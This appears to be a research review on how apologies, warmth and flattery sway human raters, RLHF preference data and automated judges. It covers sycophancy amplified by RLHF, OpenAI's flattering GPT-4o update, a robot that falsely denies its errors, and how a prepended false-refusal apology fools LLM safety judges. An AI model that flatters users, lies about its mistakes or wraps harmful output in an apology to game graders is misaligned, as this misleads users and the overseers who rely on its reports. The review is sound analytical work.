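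Among customers who used no angry words, those who called the chatbot by name were about as satisfied as the rest. Angry customers who used its name were less satisfied than those who didn't. This pattern only just reached statistical significance (p = .05) and has other possible explanations. An angry customer may use the chatbot's name sarcastically, and the chatbot's own failures may have caused the anger.

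The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they varied both the participants' anger and the chatbot's design. The 197 people in the analysis imagined that a new camera had arrived broken shortly before a trip. In the angry version, the camera had also arrived late, and customer service had already put them on hold and passed them around. They then dealt with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and wrote as "I". At the end, the chatbot said a service representative would contact them. A similar experiment used a story that made people sad instead of angry.

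| Customer's mood | Satisfaction with the automated centre (out of 5) | Satisfaction with Jamie (out of 5) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 | .23 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 | .04 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 | < .01 |

A humanlike chatbot design lowered angry customers' satisfaction and raised sad customers' satisfaction. In later experiments, Crolic and colleagues found that a humanlike chatbot also made angry customers think less of the company and less inclined to buy from it. Their explanation is that people expect more of a chatbot that resembles a person, and angry people are readier to punish it when it falls short. Two results support this explanation. The humanlike chatbot did not lower angry customers' opinions of the company when it solved the problem, and the penalty disappeared when people expected less of it.

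The researchers deliberately kept friendliness out of the main comparison, although people sometimes treat this work as evidence against friendly chatbots. They tested several faces and chose one with a neutral expression that people rated as neither warm nor cold. Unlike the automated centre, Jamie had a name, a face and a first-person voice, but a chatbot could have all or none of these whether it was warm or curt. The experiment therefore shows that seeming human can be a disadvantage with angry customers, but not how they would react to kinder wording.

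If warm language leads people to expect more competence or understanding than an AI model has, the model's failures may disappoint them more. This effect would probably be strongest for users who are already angry, perhaps because an agent has just deleted their data. Paid raters who lost nothing would have less reason to react this way, so tests with calm raters could make a warm tone look more helpful than it is for the people harmed by an error.

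### Who gets the blame

An apology can affect how much people blame someone for a mistake, but people may not see a chatbot as someone to blame. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Pavone and Meyer-Waarden (2023) found that customers blamed the company more for a service failure by a chatbot than for one by a human employee. Customers did not hold the chatbot responsible because they thought it had no intentions and no control over what happened.

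Ashktorab and colleagues found similar opinions. Their participants rated chatbots' control over their actions and responsibility for the consequences at an average of 2.53 out of 7. About four in ten said that a chatbot is only a program, and about three in ten pointed to the people who make or use it.

If a reviewer already thinks that an AI agent can't be responsible, they will assign it little blame, and an apology can't reduce that blame much. The reviewer may still blame the developer that trained the agent or the engineer who gave it access to the database. A question such as "How much blame does the agent deserve?" would not measure the blame placed on them, and a low answer would not show that the apology had worked.

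Pavone and Meyer-Waarden suggest that humanlike visual features may shift some blame away from the company. Crolic and colleagues, however, found that humanlike features hurt a company's reputation with angry customers. This apparent conflict may arise because the customers in the two studies felt different emotions. Pavone and Meyer-Waarden's customers mainly felt frustrated. Crolic and colleagues argue that people tend to feel frustrated when they blame the situation, and angry when they blame someone else and want to punish them.

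People blame robots more when the robots seem to act on their own. Mahmood and colleagues describe an earlier study of failures by teams of people and robots, in which participants generally blamed the humans most, then the robots, then the circumstances. But participants blamed a robot as much as a human if they had been told it was autonomous. Today's coding agents plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so people may blame them more readily than they blame a customer-service chatbot. If so, there would be more blame for an apology to reduce.

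A system's appearance may also affect which kind of apology works. In another experiment that Mahmood and colleagues describe, Kim and Song varied whether an AI agent had a human or a computer icon and whether it called itself "I" or an algorithm. The humanlike agent regained more trust when it accepted full responsibility, while the machinelike one regained more when it put part of the responsibility on an outside cause. The voice assistants in Mahmood and colleagues' own experiment looked like machines, yet people still preferred the one that took the blame. Mahmood and colleagues had expected this because people tend to think of talking assistants as having human characters.

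### Robots and the capacity to feel sorry

An apology may work better on people who think the apologiser can mean it. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested this with 400 people who worked alongside a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, and the person checked each serial number and approved or rejected the box. Participants gained a point for each correct decision and lost one for each mistake, and the highest scorers earned a bonus.

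One group worked with a robot that never made a mistake. For everyone else, it picked the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each mistake it did one of four things:

- **Apology.** It said it was sorry it had got the wrong box.
- **Denial.** It said it had picked the correct box, so something else must have gone wrong.
- **Promise.** It said it would do better next time.
- **Silence.** It said nothing.

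Before the task, participants rated how capable they thought the robot was of having conscious experiences, such as emotions, and of planning and acting on intentions. The researchers then measured how much each person's trust changed after the robot made a mistake and responded to it.

The more a person thought the robot could feel, the better their trust held up after it apologized. Each extra point on the rating of conscious experience was associated with 0.44 points more trust after an apology, compared with 0.15 after silence, a significant difference (p = .025). Beliefs about the robot's ability to plan and act on intentions made no detectable difference.

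Denials gave a similar result, with a gain of 0.32 for each point. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people who credit a robot with feelings find it more sincere, whether it apologises or denies the mistake. The evidence on denials is weaker, because their effect did not differ significantly from that of silence. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because the denials were false, and people who saw the robot as capable of feeling might be easier to reassure with a lie as well as with a true admission.

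The researchers measured people's beliefs rather than changing them, and people who think a robot can feel may differ in other ways, such as how much they like robots. Inattention was also a problem, and the researchers excluded and replaced 296 people who failed attention checks. The robot picked the wrong box three times in ten whatever it said, so when an apology kept trust high, the robot was not performing any better.

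In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, by contrast, people who credited chatbots with less ability to think and feel were more likely to prefer empathic apologies (p = .024). The researchers suggest that these people value considerate wording as a way of making up for what the chatbot lacks. The finding may be due to chance, because the study tested eight personal characteristics against three kinds of apology. But the two results can also both be true, since one concerns which apology people would choose and the other concerns whether they still trust the robot after hearing it.

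### Different apologies improve different judgments

Several other experiments have found that a robot's response to its own failure can improve one judgment and leave another unchanged. In one described by Mahmood and colleagues, a robot brought people the wrong drink. When it apologised and explained its mistake, they thought it more competent and trustworthy and were more willing to return. When they got a free drink instead, they were more satisfied with the service. In another experiment, people thought a robot more capable if it identified its mistake and said how it would fix it, but they found a robot that only apologised more likeable and were more willing to use it.

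Harland and colleagues mention a study with a similar result, in which an apology restored a system's likeability but did much less to restore its perceived intelligence. Developers should want graders to respond in roughly this way, because an apology is a reason to see the system as considerate but not evidence that it is intelligent.

*Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) describes a newer robot experiment in which emotional and apologetic feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Explanations and guidance helped people understand what had happened and made them more confident about finishing the task. Explanations alone could seem cold or dismissive, and people responded best when they were combined with emotional feedback. The paper's own test of recovery messages used language models as judges and had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people respond.

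Perceived severity could differ from all of these judgments. Mahmood and colleagues mention an experiment that measured it, in which people judged conversational failures more severe when they came from a smart speaker than from a humanlike robot. People also thought the speaker was less intelligent, which may have made its mistakes seem worse. But the experiment varied the machine's body rather than how warm or apologetic its words were.

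The failures in most of these experiments were also small and easy to understand, such as a mixed-up shopping item or an unanswered question, so participants had less to guess about than they would with a report of 300 deleted records.

The table below lists the main outcomes of each set of experiments. A dash means that the outcome was not a main one for that set, and "by mistake only" means that the researchers compared types of mistake but not styles of apology.

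| Experiments | What varied | Severity | Blame | Trust | Satisfaction | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Rote, explanatory or empathic apology | By mistake only, as anger and refusal to reuse | – | By mistake only | Preferred apology | By mistake only, within the severity score |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Serious or joking apology; who took the blame | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
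| Chatbots that did not understand | Appeal for patience, request to rephrase or short apology | – | Measured, but not compared between messages | – | Yes | Yes |
| Failed shoe order | Sociable or task-focused style | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the shop |
| Crolic and colleagues | Humanlike or plain chatbot; customer's mood | – | – | – | Yes | Intention to buy from the company |
| Pavone and Meyer-Waarden | Chatbot or human employee; humanlike features | – | Yes | – | – | – |
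| Esterwood and Robert | Apology, denial, promise or silence | – | – | Yes | – | – |

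## How tone enters preference data and trained models

If one person grades a reply too kindly, the harm is usually limited to that reply. But developers train models on very large numbers of such judgments, so if many raters react to tone in the same way, their reactions can shape how later models write, even if no rater misjudges the severity of an error.

### Confident answers and missed errors

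One of the first tests of how an AI model's manner affects its raters was about confidence rather than warmth. Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 model outputs, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some came from models given a hidden instruction to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. For others, the instruction was to use simple or complex language. As before, separate groups of crowdworkers scored quality and marked errors, and this time a third group rated how assertive and complex each output was.

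An instruction to sound confident might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves for each type of error and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive outputs and fewer in the cautious ones. The same was true of errors that misstated the user's request.

Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% of outputs to 24%.

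Assertiveness also correlated strongly with the quality scores (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Raters may have liked confidence for its own sake, or better outputs may have sounded more confident. The researchers suspected that training on such scores would make models more assertive, and they had some preliminary evidence. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model when the two had equal quality scores. But Cohere had also used human preference scores to train Command, though by a different method, and the two models differed in many other respects.

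### Cheerful replies on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues compared the votes with the tone of the replies. They used a language model to sort the tone into five categories, including "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful), "positive" (friendly and supportive) and "neutral" (calm and factual). They told the classifier to ignore the user's messages and judge the chatbot's manner, even if the topic was happy or sad.

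| Tone of the reply | How often it beat a neutral reply |
|---|---|
| Very positive | 63.7% |
| Positive | 58.6% |
| Negative | 36.1% |
| Very negative | 54.0% |

In the last row, very negative replies unexpectedly did better than mildly negative ones. Chen and colleagues think this reflects users who asked for abuse (e.g. "Roast me") and preferred the model that complied. If so, people were partly rewarding a tone that suited the request. A cheerful tone might therefore help less in a report that 300 customer records were deleted than in an answer about holiday plans.

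The votes also say nothing about severity. Nobody recorded which replies contained errors, or whether the voters had noticed any.

### How much a better tone could make up for

Researchers usually analyse such votes with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that links a reward model's scores to raters' choices. To separate tone from substance, one can split each reply's score into two parts:

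$$P(\text{reply 1 wins}) = \sigma\big((q_1 - q_2) + \gamma\,(t_1 - t_2)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of a reply's substance, $t$ is 1 if the reply is very positive and 0 if it is neutral, $\gamma$ is the weight that voters give to tone, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. If two replies are equally good in substance, only the tone term remains. Suppose the whole gap between very positive and neutral replies on Chatbot Arena was due to tone. Then

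$$\gamma = \ln\frac{0.637}{0.363} \approx 0.56$$

Adding 0.56 to the log-odds has these effects:

| Chance of winning on substance alone | Chance with a very positive tone against a neutral one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 36% | 50% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 94% |

The second row is the important one for error grading. If an error makes a reply lose almost two comparisons in three, a very cheerful tone would let it win about half its comparisons with a neutral reply that lacks the error. Tone matters most when the two replies are close in quality, and it would rarely make a far worse reply win.

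The assumption behind this example is almost certainly wrong to some degree, because Chen and colleagues did not assign tones to replies at random. They warn that cheerful replies may also have been better. Cheerful replies may also have been longer, and voters like long replies. The real effect of tone could instead be larger than 0.56, for example if weaker models tended to be more cheerful.

The researchers tried to separate these influences with a regression that included the models' overall strength, the length and formatting of the replies, the number of emojis and the five tones. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. These figures can't be compared directly with 0.56 because they are on a different scale. The method comes from *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, which rescales the differences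 between two replies before they enter the regression. For length, it divides the difference by the combined length of both replies, so a 20-word gap counts for much less between replies of 500 and 520 words than between replies of 20 and 40. Each coefficient therefore gives the effect of one unit on a rescaled measure, not the effect of replacing a neutral reply with a cheerful one.

The coefficients are more useful for comparing features. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, about eight times that of a very positive tone (0.029). The coefficient for the number of emojis was −0.004, so emojis don't seem to explain why cheerful replies won. When Chen and colleagues left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042. Some of the apparent advantage of cheerful replies therefore seems to come from their being longer or better formatted.

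A regression of this kind can still give misleading results. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) used a similar method on another set of votes and found that people preferred replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought, but also that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. Unmeasured factors could also explain the coefficients for tone.

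### What else the raters were rewarding

Several newer studies suggest that friendliness is a fairly minor influence on raters' choices. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model compare pairs of replies and say which one showed more of a given trait, such as confidence or politeness. They then measured how closely these labels matched people's votes:

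$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait clearly favoured one reply. Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) measures how often the votes and the labels agreed beyond chance. It is 0 when they agree half the time and 1 when they always agree. If a trait differed in every pair, a strength of 0.17 would mean that people chose the reply with more of that trait about 58% of the time.

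In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024, the traits that voters most rewarded were structured formatting (strength 0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Friendliness and enthusiasm were not in the top five. This is consistent with the 63.7% figure, which covers only pairs in which one reply was very positive and the other neutral. A trait that matters a lot in only a few pairs will have a low strength overall.

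Voters slightly penalised replies that acknowledged their own limits or uncertainty (−0.05). The effect is small but worrying for anyone who wants models to report their own errors. Training on these votes would slightly encourage a model to leave out the sentence "I have not restored them." However, the analysis shows only correlation, and replies that admitted uncertainty may often have been less useful.

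Some of these preferences were weaker among experts but still present. In a second dataset, experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs, and the strength of the preference for length was about 0.31 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. That fits Chaiken's finding that people rely less on easy cues when they are better placed to judge the content. But the five traits on which groups of judges differed most concerned length, formatting and formality, so the comparison doesn't show that experts resist warmth.

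People's preferences also depended on the subject. In a third dataset, which covered controversial and value-laden topics, people preferred politer, less casual replies than Chatbot Arena voters did.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a subtle difference in tone between the replies that people chose and those they rejected. Joy was the most common tone in both groups. The chosen replies contained slightly more joy and love, and the rejected ones slightly more anger. Most models already produce fairly cheerful replies, so raters may seldom get to choose between a warm reply and a cold one.

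Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found a clearer effect in Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. The analysis controlled for each model's scores on standard tests and let preferences vary with the type of request. On average, users preferred positive replies to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative or tentative ones. Caoui also estimated why the available models became more valuable to users over a year. For practical guidance, changes in tone, readability and formatting accounted for at least 44% of the gain. For coding, better capabilities accounted for about 71%, leaving about 29% for everything else. If the same pattern holds for errors, tone should distort ratings of coding agents less than ratings of chatbots that give advice.

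Developers have an incentive to exploit these preferences because a high rank on Chatbot Arena is good publicity. In April 2025, the site hosted an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the version Meta released to the public. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' replies to the same prompts. The experimental version's replies were almost always more enthusiastic, with a strength of 0.95 out of a possible 1. That version was also one of the models that lost rank when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone. But its replies were also almost always longer and used more bold text, so enthusiasm may account for only some of its votes.

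### Friendly replies and agreeable ones

Raters may also reward a model for telling users that they are right. The newest large study of this question, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three collections of human preferences. A language model judged whether each claim a user had made was valid and placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which people had preferred the more validating reply and subtracted the share in which they had preferred the less validating one:

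| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Overall, people preferred validating replies only modestly, and often when the user was right. This weakens the common explanation that models flatter people because raters like flattery. The large exception was Chatbot Arena, where users were much more likely to prefer replies that validated moral claims a language model had judged invalid.

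As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the preference for validation fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena. In these data, whether people became more critical as errors became more serious depended on who was choosing and what they had been asked to do.

This study measured agreement, which can come in any tone, as Cheng and colleagues' machine-like replies showed. The results are still relevant to tone because warm replies are often also agreeable in real preference data. The data don't directly show which of the two qualities raters liked, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward both.

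### From a mild preference to a strong habit

A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. Individual raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but a bias that many raters share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize this about raters working under stress but have not yet tested it. The same reasoning applies to a shared liking for warmth.

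Training can then strengthen the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which the trained model's probability of giving reply $y$ to request $x$ is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The first factor is the probability before this stage of training, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that a feature of the replies becomes more common exactly when, in the original model, it correlates positively with the exponential factor. The result holds for any feature, so it covers tone as well as flattery.

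For example, suppose that a model starts out writing warm and neutral versions of the same replies equally often. Raters prefer the warm version 64% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.56 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of a warm reply by $e^{0.56\beta}$:

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Share of replies that are warm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 94% |

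At the highest setting, the model almost never writes the neutral version, even though raters still choose it more than a third of the time. In the same way, if raters slightly preferred "I feel terrible about this" to a plain account of the damage, training could make contrition nearly universal in error reports, and reviewers would then learn even less from it about any particular error.

Raters who prefer warm replies in most comparisons will not always produce this result. In the Bradley-Terry model, the average effect depends on log-odds, so a few strong rejections can outweigh many weak preferences. Suppose that raters choose the warm reply 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the warm reply makes light of a disaster. The average log-odds are then

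$$0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times (-2.94) \approx -0.11$$

The reward model would score warm replies slightly lower on average. Raters who firmly reject cheerful accounts of serious failures can therefore offset much of a general preference for cheerfulness, if they notice the failures.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism with questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models scored agreement above correction, on average, for 30% to 40% of these prompts. The researchers then drew several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more replies, the kept reply agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. They did not run the same test for warmth.

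Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who judge replies to their own prompts may be especially prone to reward agreement, because they often believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims would fit this idea, since its voters write their own prompts, but those voters also differ from the other groups of raters in many other ways.

### Training models to be warm

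Warmth can affect how many errors replies contain, as well as whether raters miss or forgive them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to be warmer and then tested their accuracy.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to add empathy, informal language and phrases that validated the user's feelings. They told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and the facts exactly the same. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies, and tested the original and warm models with questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

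The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and a statement of admiration for the model | 5.2 |
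| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for a plain question.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. Something about the warm rewriting, rather than retraining itself, therefore caused the damage.

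Shorter replies and reduced capability did not explain the gap either. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877, but the increase in errors was still 7.0 points after the researchers controlled for length. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

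Friendliness itself may not have been the cause. The warm training replies contained validating language, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may also validate their beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. A developer who added only greetings and offers of help might see a smaller effect. The models also learned by imitation, without any preference data, so the experiment doesn't show that raters cause the problem. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness.

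Among the models in this experiment, a warm reply was more likely to be wrong, unlike in a matched pair, where tone is unrelated to accuracy. Readers therefore had reason to trust warm replies a little less, but people seem to trust them more. Suppose that a neutral model is wrong 20% of the time and that users accept half of its wrong answers. If training it to be warm raised its error rate by 7.4 percentage points, and warmth doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer, as Yazan and colleagues estimated, the number of wrong answers that users accept would rise from 10 in every 100 answers to about 18. This calculation combines two quite different experiments, so it only illustrates how the effects could add up.

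### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed what can happen when users' approval has too much influence on training. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The problem went well beyond a friendly tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update tried to please users by flattering them, but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

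ChatGPT users can rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The update added a reward based on these ratings to the others OpenAI used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies and that this probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback and its memory of past conversations, and it did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

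The checks before release also relied partly on what people liked. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of its standard tests generally looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. It released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

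The testers, whose job was to examine the model's manner, noticed that something was wrong, which shows that people can notice excessive warmth. Users judging one reply at a time mostly approved. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the figures looked good.

In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Timing matters especially for errors, because a thumbs-up can reflect only what the user knows at that moment. For example, the developer whose agent had set up an oversized database did not notice the mistake for six months.

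## How automated judges respond to apologies and friendliness

Careful human grading is too slow and expensive for everyday development, so developers often use an automated judge, a language model that scores other models' outputs or picks the better of two. These judges still depend on human judgment, because developers train them partly on human preferences and check them against human labels. They also affect which outputs people review. If a developer uses a judge to select outputs for human review, and the judge rates a harmful output as safe because it opens politely, no reviewer will grade that output.

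### An apology in front of a harmful answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 automated judges from five model families, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, other sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Several models answered the prompts, and the judges compared 2,303 pairs of answers, choosing the safer one in each pair or calling a tie.

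The researchers then added short pieces of text to the answers. One was an opening apology, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The rest of the answer stayed the same, so in one example the apology came right before a set of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Another addition was a friendly closing offer, "Is there anything else I can help you with?"

In one test, a judge compared an answer with an altered copy of it, so the right verdict was a tie. The score was the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. In the other test, which was closer to normal use, a judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they altered all of its answers.

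| Added text | Altered copy against the original (points) | Change in a model's win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening apology | −49 to 97, median 48 | −8 to 15, median 6 |
| Closing offer | −17 to 10, median 0 | −1 to 2, median 0 |

Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy by at least 39 points, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. Only Command R clearly favoured the copy without the apology. The apology had almost no effect on the larger Command R Plus. The closing offer had little effect on most judges.

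A 15-point shift would lift a model from winning half its comparisons to winning 65%. That figure also came from GPT-4 Turbo, whose win rates moved by only half a point when the researchers repeated the test on unchanged answers. The apology probably mattered less in the second test because fewer comparisons were close.

These judges compared the safety of two texts, which is closer to rating severity than picking a preferred text is. The harmful part was identical in both, so the apology should have made no difference. But the scores don't show where the judgment went wrong. A judge may have mistaken the apologetic answer for a refusal and missed the harmful text, or it may have detected the harmful text and still rated that answer safer.

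The results are also weak evidence of how judges respond to contrition, because the apology was part of a false refusal. Models often apologise when they refuse unsafe requests, so this wording usually accompanies safe answers, and it misled the judges here because the refusal was false. An agent that writes "I am so sorry" about 300 deleted customer records is reporting a failure, not refusing a request. Apologies in such reports usually accompany failures, so a judge that relied on the same sort of association might mark the report down. The researchers also didn't test the refusal without "I'm sorry", so the effect of the apology itself is unknown even for refusals.

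Measuring agreement with human annotators would not have revealed the judges' bias towards apologies. The judges agreed with the majority of annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. The larger Llama 3 model had the highest agreement and a 66-point bias towards the apology, while Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement and almost no bias. If most of the safe answers in a sample contain apologies, a judge can match the human labels by looking only for apologies. The annotators judged only the original answers, so the added apology might have fooled them too.

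### Flattery judged by models and by people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people and automated judges the same pairs of answers to 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to validate the user's view and mirror the user's language, and then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable wording. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

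GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority of them preferred the agreeable version only about 50% of the time.

It is tempting to conclude that people see through flattery. But people who saw through it and minded would have preferred the neutral version, and they didn't do that either. The raters also had little in common. The researchers measured agreement by giving each pair a score of 1 if the three raters were unanimous and 2/3 if they split two to one, leaving out ties and three-way splits. The average was 74.1%. If three people choose between two answers at random, they are unanimous a quarter of the time, and the expected score is

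$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 75\%$$

The raters agreed about as often as they would by chance. Perhaps most of them thought the two versions equally good, or some liked the flattery and others disliked it. An average of 50% fits either explanation. If the raters were divided, a company whose raters came mostly from one group would get quite different preference data.

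The raters were also paid participants, and the flattery they read was about a stranger's opinion. If people who write their own prompts are more likely to reward agreement, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, the 50% figure is better evidence about paid raters than about users.

The study gives little support to the idea that automated judges favour flattery because of human preference data. Four reward models trained on a large public collection of such data favoured the agreeable version no more often than people did. They were still poor substitutes for the human raters, disagreeing with the majority on about 41% of individual pairs. After being retrained to reject flattery, they disagreed on about 44%, a difference well within the range of chance.

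Flattery has less influence when one answer is clearly better. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers, added flattery to the one people had rejected, and removed any from the one they had preferred. Four strong general-purpose models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, reversed 8% to 15% of their previously correct verdicts. Four smaller models fine-tuned specifically for grading reversed 30% to 50%.

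Both ranges are rough. Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway because the judges were inconsistent. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. However, the researchers discarded pairs on which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, no longer chose the better answer. They did this to remove rewrites that had changed the quality of an answer, but it may also have removed the most persuasive flattery.

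### Are automated judges easier to sway than people?

Flattery swayed the general-purpose judges more than it swayed paid raters. However, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that language models showed a smaller halo effect than human benchmarks. They also showed a larger "virtuous victim" effect, which is the tendency to think someone more moral because they have been wronged.

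Studies of court decisions test leniency more directly. *Judge AI* (2026) tested GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal that professional judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions made the defendant sympathetic, and some had a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction. Sympathy influenced the professional judges, but GPT-4o mostly followed precedent. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction, it upheld the conviction every time. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that other leading models also tended to disregard sympathy. In its own experiment, which used GPT-5 and a different case, neither the model nor the professional judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

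The sympathy in these cases came from facts about the parties, not from how anyone wrote, so the cases are only indirect evidence about tone. They still make it unsafe to assume that people would react as an automated judge does. A developer who finds that an apology moves an automated judge's score by 15 points would have to test the same matched pairs on people to learn how the apology affects human judgments.

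### Emotional answers and the judges of 2026

Most of the judges described so far are old by now. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five current ones in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used 150 questions in mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one of them clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten each answer in four emotional tones without changing its conclusion. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same after one answer in the pair became emotional, for the median judge of the five:

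| Tone | Tone on the clearer answer | Tone on the less clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 56% | 98% |
| Sad | 25% | 99% |
| Angry | 20% | 99% |
| Fearful | 24% | 98% |

The automated judges penalized emotional language. The typical judge chose the clearer answer 97% of the time when neither answer was emotional, but only 30% of the time when the clearer one was emotional. The judges penalized cheerfulness least, but a cheerful tone hardly ever led them to choose the weaker answer.

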